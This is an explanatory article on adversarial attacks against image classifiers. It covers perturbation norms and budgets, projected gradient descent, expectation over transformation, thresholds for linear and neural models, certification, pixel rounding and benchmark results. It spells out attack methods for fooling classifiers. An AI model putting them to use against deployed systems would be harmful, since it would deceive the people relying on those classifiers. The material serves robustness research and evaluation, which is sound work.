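# When adversarial attacks fail: perturbation budgets and transformation sets that are too small or too large

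## What an attack searches for and the ways it can fail

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, while its true label stays the same. The usual case is a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels. A person still sees the same animal, but the model reports a different one. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), early work dealt with older systems such as spam filters, and the subject grew after Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that deep neural networks were vulnerable too.

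Some attackers want to get a malicious program past a detector. Researchers also attack models to test them, because random testing rarely finds rare faults. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An adversary who looks for the fault may find it directly.

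An attacker must keep the altered input close to the original, and in many settings the input must also keep its effect after printing, photography, rotation or noise. Attacks under these limits often fail, and the cause may be the limits themselves, the search, or the rule for counting successes.

### The classifier and the perturbation ball

An image classifier takes an input x, a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 3,072. The classifier returns a probability P(k | x) for each class k and predicts the class with the highest probability. If y is the true label, the margin is the score for y minus the highest score among the other classes. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

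Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, commonly the cross-entropy L(x, y) = −log P(y | x). With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the true class gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, using the gradient ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Computing it exactly requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

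Researchers commonly use three norms to measure the change δ = x′ − x between the original x and the altered input x′. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed. For δ = (0.03, −0.01, 0, 0.02), these norms are 0.03, about 0.037 and 3. The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance the attacker may use, and the perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within that distance of x.

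A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without its norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, uses ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 in ℓ2 for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. (The denominator is 255 because pixel values often run from 0 to 255.) An attacker who changes all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

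The right norm also depends on the task. Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 for inputs made of yes-or-no features, and they point out that a malware author may not need to keep the change small, as long as the program still does its damage.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any class other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a class c the attacker chose beforehand. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines both goals this way. The targeted goal is harder, so a ball may contain an untargeted adversarial example but no targeted one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet, because this large photograph collection has many similar classes, and confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may not be a meaningful error.

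Some definitions require the model to give x′ a wrong label, while others require only a label different from the one it gave x. The two agree when the model classifies x correctly. If the model misclassifies x, a perturbation that changes the prediction may correct the mistake.

### Projected gradient descent

An untargeted attack with a fixed budget is a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise L(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

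A targeted attack maximises log P(c | x′) under the same constraints. An attack can also search for the shortest perturbation that causes the error. Its length is the other measure of robustness that Carlini and colleagues describe, and it is the smallest budget at which an attack on this input can succeed.

The loss is only a stand-in for the attacker's goal. If the true class has probability 0.40, the cross-entropy loss is 0.92, however the remaining probability is divided. The prediction is correct if every other class has at most 0.10, but wrong if one of them has 0.45. Some attacks therefore optimise the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class instead.

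Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this maximisation as the inner half of a larger problem, in which the trainer picks weights that keep the attacker's best loss low. Their method for the inner half is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ).

The attack starts at x or at a random point in the ball. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss at the current point xₖ and keeps only the sign of each entry. Every value with a non-zero gradient then moves by the same step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π moves the result to the nearest permitted point. For ℓ∞, Π clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range. A targeted attack replaces y with c and reverses the sign of the step.

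To illustrate the procedure, let x = (120, 60, 252) be three pixel values on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 3. Suppose the gradient's signs stay (+, −, +).

| Step | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (123, 57, 255) | (123, 57, 255) |
| 2 | (126, 54, 258) | (126, 54, 255) |
| 3 | (129, 51, 258) | (128, 52, 255) |

The first two values end at the edge of the ball. The third stops after a change of 3 because 255 is the brightest value a pixel can have, so it can't use the rest of its budget in that direction. In the ℓ2 version, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation. For example, if δ has length 0.8 and the budget is 0.5, the projection multiplies every entry of δ by 0.625.

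The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. PGD can change direction as the gradient changes, but the loss has many local maxima, and PGD may stop at a low one. Attackers therefore restart it from several random points. Even then, as Mądry and colleagues concede, an isolated higher maximum may remain somewhere in the ball.

### Expectation over transformation

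PGD assumes that the model receives exactly the x′ that the attacker made. This assumption fails when the model sees a printed picture through a camera, because the picture arrives rotated, rescaled and differently lit. Let t be a function that applies one such change, so that the model receives t(x′), and let T be the transformation distribution from which t is drawn. Athalye and Sutskever (2017) proposed an attack for these conditions, called expectation over transformation (EOT), in a short paper, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok developed it in a longer version published under the same title in 2018.

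For flat images, the longer paper uses a T that rescales by a factor between 0.9 and 1.4, rotates by up to 22.5° either way, shifts the image within the frame, lightens or darkens it by up to 0.05, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. EOT looks for one x′ that works across all of this. With Eₜ for the average over transformations drawn from T, and d for a distance between images, the problem is:

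maximise Eₜ[ log P(c | t(x′)) ], subject to Eₜ[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1.

The 2017 paper limited the ℓ∞ distance between x′ and x, as PGD does. The longer version instead limits the expected distance after transformation, because the attacker may control something that is not fed directly to the model, such as the colour pattern on a solid object. In that case, the relevant distance is the visible difference between two views of the object.

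A change can satisfy a limit on expected distance and still be conspicuous in some views. If it produces a distance of 0.4 in a quarter of the views and none in the rest, the expected distance is 0.1, which is within a limit of 0.15. An ε for EOT can therefore be compared with an ε for PGD only if both limit the same distance.

In practice Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty and maximise Eₜ[ log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]. The number λ sets a price on distance, and the attacker learns how much distance the perturbation used only after the run. Their d is the Euclidean distance in a colour space designed to match human vision. Each step of the search goes as follows:

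1. Draw a batch of transformations from T and apply each of them to the current x′.
2. For each transformed copy, compute the log-probability of the target class and subtract the distance penalty.
3. Trace the gradient back through the classifier and then through the transformation, to find how each value of x′ affects the result.
4. Average these gradients over the batch, move x′ along the average, and clip it to the valid pixel range.
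5. Draw fresh transformations and repeat.

Averaging the gradients is valid because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The tracing in step 3 requires a differentiable transformation. Many transformations, including rescaling, rotation and brightness changes, have the form t(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a constant, so the gradient is passed back by multiplying it by the transpose of A. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues use the same form to model the rendering of a textured solid object for a fixed pose and lighting.

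Drawing new transformations at each step matters because an optimiser that used the same few every time could fit x′ to those and not to the settings between them. New poses of solid objects take a lot of computation, so for these objects the method uses batches of 40 and reuses up to 80% of each batch, which leaves at least 8 new poses per step.

Wiyatno and colleagues note that EOT can be combined with any attack that works by optimisation. An untargeted version maximises the average loss on the true label. Success is the share of transformations under which the model gives the wanted answer, and average log-probability can rank inputs in a different order. For example, with two equally likely views, an input that gives the target class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average log-probability of −1.20. A second input that gives 0.35 in both views has −1.05, so it scores higher under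 EOT. But if another class has 0.40 in both views of the second input, that input fails in both, while the first input succeeds in one.

### Limits that are too small and limits that are too large

Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok (2018) describe two cases in which EOT fails. It fails when the attacker is confined to "too small of a" ℓp ball (a ball in a norm such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2), which they say is true of any adversarial attack. It also fails when the distribution of transformations is too "large". Their example is a function that replaces every pixel with a random value.

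The number of transformations is a poor measure of how large a transformation set is. There are infinitely many rotations of less than one degree, but together they may disturb an attack less than a single heavy blur. The size that matters depends on how much the transformations destroy and how far the changes they require in x′ conflict. The limits on the ball and the transformation set also depend on each other, because a ball that is large enough for an attack on the untransformed image may be too small when the same x′ must also work after rotation.

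Each limit can also be too loose. A ball can be so large that it contains images whose true label has changed. Croce and colleagues define the permitted set so that every point in it should keep the label y, and to that end they use budgets established in the literature. For CIFAR-10, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes images at ε = 8/255 as perceptually similar to the originals, while at 32/255 the changes are obvious and in many cases alter the true label. With no limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a model that answers "dog" would be right.

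The transformation set T can also be too narrow for the conditions the input will meet. EOT optimises over the T that the attacker chose and gives no guarantee outside it. If T contains rotations of up to 22.5° and the camera is tilted by 60°, the picture may have no effect even if the search over T was perfect.

### Three outcomes that share the name of failure

If an attack finds no adversarial example, the ball may contain none. Establishing this requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard for ℓp balls even with a single-layer network, so no known method is efficient in every case.

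Alternatively, the ball may contain an adversarial example that the search missed because it took too few steps, used a poor step size or stopped at a poor local maximum. Gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead the attack, can also make the search fail. Carlini and colleagues stress that it need not shrink the set of adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that published figures therefore rest on an approximate worst case, and that later attacks have frequently overturned them.

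Finally, the attack may return an input that changes the model's prediction but does not count as a success, because the input's true label has also changed or because it lies outside the agreed ball. For example, if a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 does not by itself refute the claim, because on an image with 3,072 values that budget permits an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5.

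These outcomes determine how to read a robustness score. Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. In practice researchers report the share that survives the strongest attack they tried, which is an upper bound on the strict figure. Certificates supply a lower bound. (The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* puts it in terms of the loss, where the directions reverse: a search gives a lower bound on the worst loss and a provable method an upper bound.)

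Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. An attack finds valid adversarial examples for 30 of the 90, and certificates prove that the model is robust on 35 of the remaining 60. Robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, because the other 25 images could belong to either of the first two outcomes. The attack success rate is 30 out of 90, or 33%. It needs to be reported separately because, as *RobustBlack* (2024) observes, robust accuracy also depends on the model's accuracy before the attack.

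With transformations, success also requires a threshold, such as causing the intended error on at least 90% of the draws from T. If EOT reaches only 70%, there may be no input in the ball that reaches 90%, or a longer search with larger batches might have found one. If EOT reaches 95% in simulation but the printed picture fails in front of a camera, the search succeeded, and the problem is the choice of T or the model of the printer.

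## How large the ball must be to contain an adversarial example

A ball around an input contains no adversarial example if its radius ε is smaller than the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction for that input. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the size of this perturbation for a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score f. The size is the norm of the smallest r for which f(x) and f(x + r) differ in sign, and a point exactly on the boundary, where the score is zero, counts as a flip. A short calculation gives this size exactly for a linear classifier but only estimates it for a neural network. For a network, proofs bound the true value from below and successful attacks bound it from above.

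### The threshold for a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the products. It predicts one class if the total w·x is positive and the other if negative. On a correctly classified input, the margin m is the absolute value of this total. A perturbation δ changes the total by w·δ regardless of x, so the attacker needs a δ within the budget that moves the total towards zero by at least m.

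Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best attack moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This changes the total by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best δ points along w, and the change is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights. The general rule pairs each norm ℓq with a dual norm ℓq*, where 1/q + 1/q* = 1. By Hölder's inequality, no permitted δ can change the total by more than ε times the dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖*. This gives the threshold:

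a perturbation that flips the prediction exists if and only if ε · ‖w‖* ≥ m.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, prove the result in this form. The result covers every flip, including those that also change the true label. An attacker who must preserve the true label has fewer directions to choose from and may need a larger budget.

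Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies both the margin and the dual norm of the weights by ten, so the threshold doesn't change. More extreme scores therefore don't by themselves make a classifier harder to attack. The threshold depends on the margin relative to the dual norm, and Vilucchio and colleagues point out that penalizing this norm during training can make a linear classifier more robust.

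For example, suppose a classifier for 32-by-32-pixel images has 3,072 weights, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01, and an image has a margin of 0.5.

| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of the weights | Smallest ε that allows a flip |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72 | 0.5 / 30.72 ≈ 0.0163, or about 4.2/255 |
| ℓ2 | 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.554 | 0.5 / 0.554 ≈ 0.90 |

Every attack on this image fails with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, however long it runs, but a single gradient step succeeds with 5/255 if the pixel range allows a large enough change.

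The two thresholds differ by a factor of 55.4, the square root of 3,072, but the same perturbation reaches both. All the weights have the same size, so the best attack under either norm changes each value by 0.0163, which gives an ℓ2 distance of √(3,072 × 0.0163²) ≈ 0.90. The factor is smaller when the weights differ in size. It would be 10 if only 100 weights were non-zero and these had equal size, and 1 if only one weight were non-zero.

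The formula does not account for the limits of the pixel range. Suppose a fifth of the values are already fully dark or fully bright and the attack needs to push them further. The absolute values of the remaining weights sum to about 24.6, and the ℓ∞ threshold rises to 5.2/255. An ℓ0 budget depends on the pixel range even more directly, because it limits only how many values change. If every value starts at 0.5, each can move by at most 0.5, which changes the score by 0.005, so the attacker has to change 100 of them.

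Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on this classifier. If each value moved up or down by 4.15/255 at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.009, far short of 0.5. Fawzi and colleagues prove that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than adversarial noise by a factor proportional to √d. That factor is a ratio between the sizes of two kinds of perturbation under the same norm, whereas the factor of 55.4 is a ratio between two norms of the same perturbation.

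Even a classifier that makes no mistakes can be fooled by a very small perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with square images of d pixels that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in vertical-line images and darker by a in horizontal-line images. A linear classifier can sort these images perfectly by adding up the pixels, but it then relies on brightness alone. For a vertical-line image, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary subtracts a from every pixel. Its ℓ2 norm is a√d, which is 0.1 if d = 25 and a = 0.02. In the four-pixel version, a quadratic classifier that detects the direction of the line changes its answer only when the line itself visibly changes.

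### From a linear score to a neural network

A neural network has no single list of weights that connects the input to the score, but its margin is nearly linear close to most images. Let m(x) be the margin between the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and let g be the gradient of this margin at x. For a small δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g·δ.

The gradient g replaces the weights, so the estimated threshold is m(x) / ‖g‖*. Each rival class has its own estimate. Suppose a network's score for "dog" exceeds its score for "cat" by 6 and its score for "horse" by 8, and the gradients of these differences have ℓ1 norms of 400 and 1,000. The estimated ℓ∞ thresholds are 6/400 = 0.015, or 3.8/255, for "cat" and 8/1,000 = 0.008, or 2.0/255, for "horse". "Horse" is therefore the better target for the attacker, even though "cat" has the higher score.

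If the network were linear across the whole ball, the fast gradient sign method would find the best ℓ∞ perturbation in one step, and PGD could not improve on it. Comparing the two attacks therefore shows how far the linear estimate can be trusted. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), an undefended WideResNet-28, a common image network, classified 93.0% of clean images correctly. A single step of 8/255 reduced this to 28.0%, and PGD with the same budget reduced it to zero. A single step twice as large, 16/255, still left 18.5%. The ball of radius 8/255 therefore contained an adversarial example for every tested image, but one step using the gradient at the starting point often failed to find it.

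Other networks are closer to linear. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) attacked an undefended EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. One gradient step cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 3.5%, and a stronger attack cut it only slightly further, to 0.2%.

The estimate goes wrong because the gradient changes as the input moves. Along a fixed direction, a better approximation of the margin after a change of size ε is m − sε + ½cε², where m is the initial margin, s is the initial slope and c is the curvature. The table uses the margin of 0.5 and the slope of 30.72 from the linear example.

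| Curvature c | Budget at which the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|
| −800 | 3.5/255 |
| 0 | 4.2/255 |
| 800 | 6.0/255 |
| 1,000 | none |

With a curvature of 1,000, the margin falls to about 0.03 and then rises again. An attack that moves only in this direction fails at every budget, but one that changes direction may still succeed.

Training can create this kind of curvature. One network in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* was trained on single-step adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 57.0% against a single step of 8/255, but only 3.0% against PGD. Following its initial gradient raised the loss at first but led to a poor result for the attack later.

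An adversarial region can also be so narrow that the gradient at x does not reveal it. Stalder and colleagues analyse a worst case in which a thin cylinder of misclassified points runs from the edge of the ball almost to the original image. Limiting the curvature of the decision boundary sets a minimum thickness for the cylinder but does not prevent it from coming close to the image.

### Proving that a ball is empty

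To prove that a ball contains no adversarial example, a certificate has to cover every point in the ball. One way is to bound how fast the margin m can fall. The margin has a Lipschitz constant K on the ball if |m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ K‖x′ − x‖ for every x′ inside. It can then fall by at most Kε within a distance of ε, so the ball contains no adversarial example if m(x) > Kε. For a linear classifier, K is the dual norm of the weights, and the certificate covers every radius below the exact threshold, m(x)/K.

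The simplest way to find K for a network is to take the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and multiply these factors together. The product is a limit for the whole network, but it is usually too high because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

A network with one input value t and two hidden units shows the effect:

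- h₁ = max(0, 10t − 5)
- h₂ = max(0, 5 − 10t)
- margin = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

A ReLU, max(0, ·), turns negative numbers into zero and never increases a distance. At t = 0.5 both units are zero and the margin is 1.5. The first layer stretches distances by at most √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 and the second by at most √2 ≈ 1.41, so their product gives K = 20. This proves that the ball contains no adversarial example for any ε below 1.5/20 = 0.075. But only one of the units can be above zero at a time, so the true slope is never more than 10, and the margin reaches zero only at a distance of 0.15, twice the certified distance.

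Exact verification closes this gap. A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches between zero and a positive value. A verifier can therefore split the ball into regions where the same units stay active and compute the lowest margin in each. In the example with ε = 0.1, t lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.5, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 1. Above 0.5, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1. The lowest margin is 0.5 in both regions, so the ball contains no adversarial example.

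The difficulty is that each unit that can switch inside the ball may double the number of patterns. Twenty such units allow about a million patterns, and 300 allow more than 10⁹⁰. Verifiers save work by ruling out many patterns at once, but this is harder with a larger ε because more units can switch.

Relaxed verification avoids the full split by replacing the possible values of the units with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the margin is positive everywhere in the larger set, the ball contains no adversarial example. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the negative margin may belong to a combination of values that no input produces.

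Interval arithmetic, the version that needs the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. In the example, both units range from 0 to 1, so the lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails even though the ball contains no adversarial example. A tighter relaxation bounds each unit from above with a straight line. With z = 10t − 5, which lies between −1 and 1, the lines give h₁ ≤ (1 + z)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Their sum is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds. Unlike the intervals, the lines account for one unit falling as the other rises.

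Developers can also train a network so that relaxed bounds on it are tight. The RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 includes one such five-layer network, from 2020. It is certified robust on 32.24% of the test images and withstands attack on 32.64%, so its robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The most robust network on the list is 73.71% accurate under attack, but the list gives no certified figure for it. The 2020 result is too old to show what current verifiers can do.

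Other certification methods average a model's outputs over random noise or random deletions. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) used random deletions to certify predictions on CIFAR-10 against a median of 7 changed pixels.

### The floor set by 8-bit images

An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software that saves an altered image rounds every value to the nearest of these levels. A change of less than half a level, about 0.002 on the scale from 0 to 1, disappears, and a change of between half a level and one and a half levels becomes one level. If a model reads only 8-bit files, an ℓ∞ ball with ε below 1/255 contains no image the model can read except the original, so no attack can succeed.

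Some well-known adversarial examples fall below this floor, including one in which a faint pattern makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that the pattern is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store it. This limit applies only when the attacker has to upload such a file rather than pass decimal numbers straight to the network.

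Rounding can also defeat an attack above the floor. In the linear example, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation changes each value by 4.15 levels, which rounds to 4 when the attacker saves the file. Flipping the classification requires a total change of 12,750 levels across the image, but moving all 3,072 values by 4 levels gives only 12,288, so the saved image keeps its original classification. The attacker must move 462 of the values by 5 levels instead, which raises the required budget from 4.15/255 to 5/255.

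In a large image, rounding to whole pixel levels can erase an ℓ2 perturbation that is spread evenly. If an attacker spreads a budget of 0.5 over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, each value moves by 2.3 levels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same budget moves each by only a third of a level, which rounding removes. The attacker therefore has to concentrate the change in fewer values. Moving n values by one level each uses an ℓ2 distance of √n/255, so a budget of 0.5 can move at most 16,256 values by one level, about 11% of the image.

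### Budgets that suffice today

The standard budgets are large enough to fool undefended models on nearly every image. On RobustBench, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 drops from 94.78% to 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.51, Stalder and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their undefended network from 74.5% to 1.3%, so about 98% of the images it had classified correctly have an adversarial example within that distance.

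An attack can succeed by changing very few pixels if it can change each one freely. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* cites a 2017 attack that changed an average of 5.9 pixels per image on CIFAR-10. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks with budgets of 5 and 10 pixels on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 20 pixels on defended ones.

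Attacks succeed at all of these budgets, but a particular image may need a much smaller perturbation. The minimum also varies between undefended networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack.

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, raises the budget needed to fool the model for many inputs. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records lower accuracies found by attacks designed for a particular defence. The table shows the leading entries at the standard budgets. The ℓ2 and ImageNet rows come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which found that the newest model on the lists dated from 2024.

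| Dataset and budget | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

In the first row, the network misclassifies 6.32% of the images before any attack, and the attacks found adversarial examples for another 20%.

The robust accuracies in the other two rows, for ℓ2 and ImageNet, are probably somewhat too high because they come only from AutoAttack. Both models use MeanSparse, an operator added after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place. An attack that replaced the operator's gradient with a more useful approximation lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. A second MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%.

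ImageNet also has a higher published score than the one in the table. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% ℓ∞ robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record, for a very large model trained on web-scale data.

Robust accuracy has to be read alongside clean accuracy. An attacker cannot change the predictions of a classifier that gives every image the same label, but such a classifier is useless. Bunzel compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones and found that none matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model. The ImageNet model in the table is 12.2 points behind.

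Progress on CIFAR-10 has been substantial but has taken a lot of computation. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD now scores 44.04% on RobustBench at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* with a network trained on 300 million synthetic images using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They extrapolated from smaller training runs and estimated that existing methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human performance on attacked images. They put human performance at around 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

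## How dimension and restricted access change the required size

The thresholds in the previous section are for an attacker who can change every value of the input. An attacker who controls only some of the pixels, or one sensor out of several, usually needs a larger perturbation, because the search is limited to part of the perturbation ball. The required size also depends on the total number of values in the input, although theoretical and experimental results differ on how much.

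### Attacks confined to random directions

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculate how much larger a perturbation must be when the attacker can use only m of the d dimensions of the input space. (Here m is the number of directions, no longer the margin.) They draw m directions at random and let the attacker combine them in any proportions, which gives a set of possible perturbations called a subspace. They prove that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation in this subspace that changes the classifier's output is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall.

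The linear case shows where the square root comes from. The best ℓ2 perturbation points along the weights w, but the attacker can use only the part of w that lies in the subspace. For a random subspace of m dimensions, that part has on average m/d of the squared length of w, and so about √(m/d) of its length. The perturbation therefore has to be about √(d/m) times as long, or √100 = 10 times with 1% of the directions. In the linear example from the previous section, where the ℓ2 threshold was 0.90, an attacker with 31 random directions out of 3,072 would need an ℓ2 perturbation of about 9.

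The theorem gives a range around √(d/m) because the required perturbation size varies between random subspaces. For a two-class linear classifier and a random subspace with at least 250 directions, the true factor lies between 0.89 and 1.14 times √(d/m) with more than 70% probability.

For neural networks, the result also requires a nearly flat decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side. If the attacker can use only 1% of the directions, the ball's radius must be at least about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. The range then widens to roughly 0.9 to 1.5 times √(d/m).

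"Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise" tests the formula that an attack restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d input dimensions needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attack. The tests used two small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, with a new random subspace for each of 1,000 images. Even when the attack could use only 1% of the directions, the measured increase averaged only 4% to 10% more than √(d/m). Another test allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes in the image. This left about one direction in 228, so the formula predicts a perturbation 15 times as large. The altered photograph still looked the same as the original, but the network misclassified it.

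### Why random noise is a weak attack

Random noise is the case m = 1, because the attacker draws one random direction and chooses only how far to move along it. The factor is then on the order of √d, as for linear classifiers in the previous section, which is about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If the attacker can combine ten random directions, the factor falls to about 123.

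When the input dimension d is large, random noise is almost at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of its length lies along that path. Suppose the shortest adversarial perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has length 0.1 and the boundary nearby is flat. Noise of length 1 typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by about 0.018, and it crosses the boundary in fewer than one draw in 50 million. A model can therefore pass random-noise tests and still have adversarial examples well within the tested distance.

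*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended this result to other kinds of noise. For noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball, the factor is the ratio of the weights' ℓ1 norm to their ℓ2 norm, ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂. If the weights point in a random direction, this ratio is about 0.8√d, or 44 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The factor can be much smaller for some classifiers. If a linear classifier depends on only one input value, the ratio is 1, and random ℓ∞ noise is about as strong as an attack. Gaussian noise that varies mostly along the classifier's weight vector is also far stronger than noise with the same total variance spread evenly over all directions.

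### Access to a tenth of the pixels

The √(d/m) theorem covers only the ℓ2 norm, and it concerns the shortest perturbation for one image rather than the success rate at a fixed budget. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured success rates under several norms. They attacked a small network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each image, they picked a random set of input values, ran 16 steps of PGD that could change only those values, and recorded whether the model misclassified the result. They repeated this over a grid of 32 budgets and 32 set sizes for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 8 of each for ImageNet.

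Their success rate is the model's error rate after the attack, so it includes images that the model already got wrong. It fell substantially only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the values. Godfrey and colleagues also found that the curves for different set sizes almost coincide if success is plotted against

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here dim V is the number of values the attacker may change, dim X is the total number of values, and the budget is measured in the ℓp norm. For ℓ∞, q = 1 and the attacker's effective budget is proportional to the share of values it may change. For ℓ2, q = 2 and the effective budget is proportional to the square root of that share, which is consistent with the √(d/m) theorem.

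| Share of values open to the attacker | Budget needed under ℓ∞ | Budget needed under ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ε | ε |
| 10% | 10ε | 3.2ε |
| 1% | 100ε | 10ε |

Compared with an attacker that can change every value, one limited to a tenth of them needs ten times the budget under ℓ∞ and about three times under ℓ2. The restriction is as severe under ℓ2 as under ℓ∞, because each value the attacker can change has to move about ten times as far in both cases. The ℓ2 norm grows less because fewer values move.

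The linear threshold from the previous section follows the same law, because only the weights of the values the attacker can change count towards the dual norm. A random tenth of the values carries on average a tenth of the sum of |wᵢ|^q, and taking the q-th root gives the exponent 1/q. In the example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a margin of 0.5, an attacker who can change only 307 values needs an ℓ∞ budget of 0.163, or 41.5/255, instead of 4.2/255. The ℓ2 threshold rises from 0.90 to 2.85.

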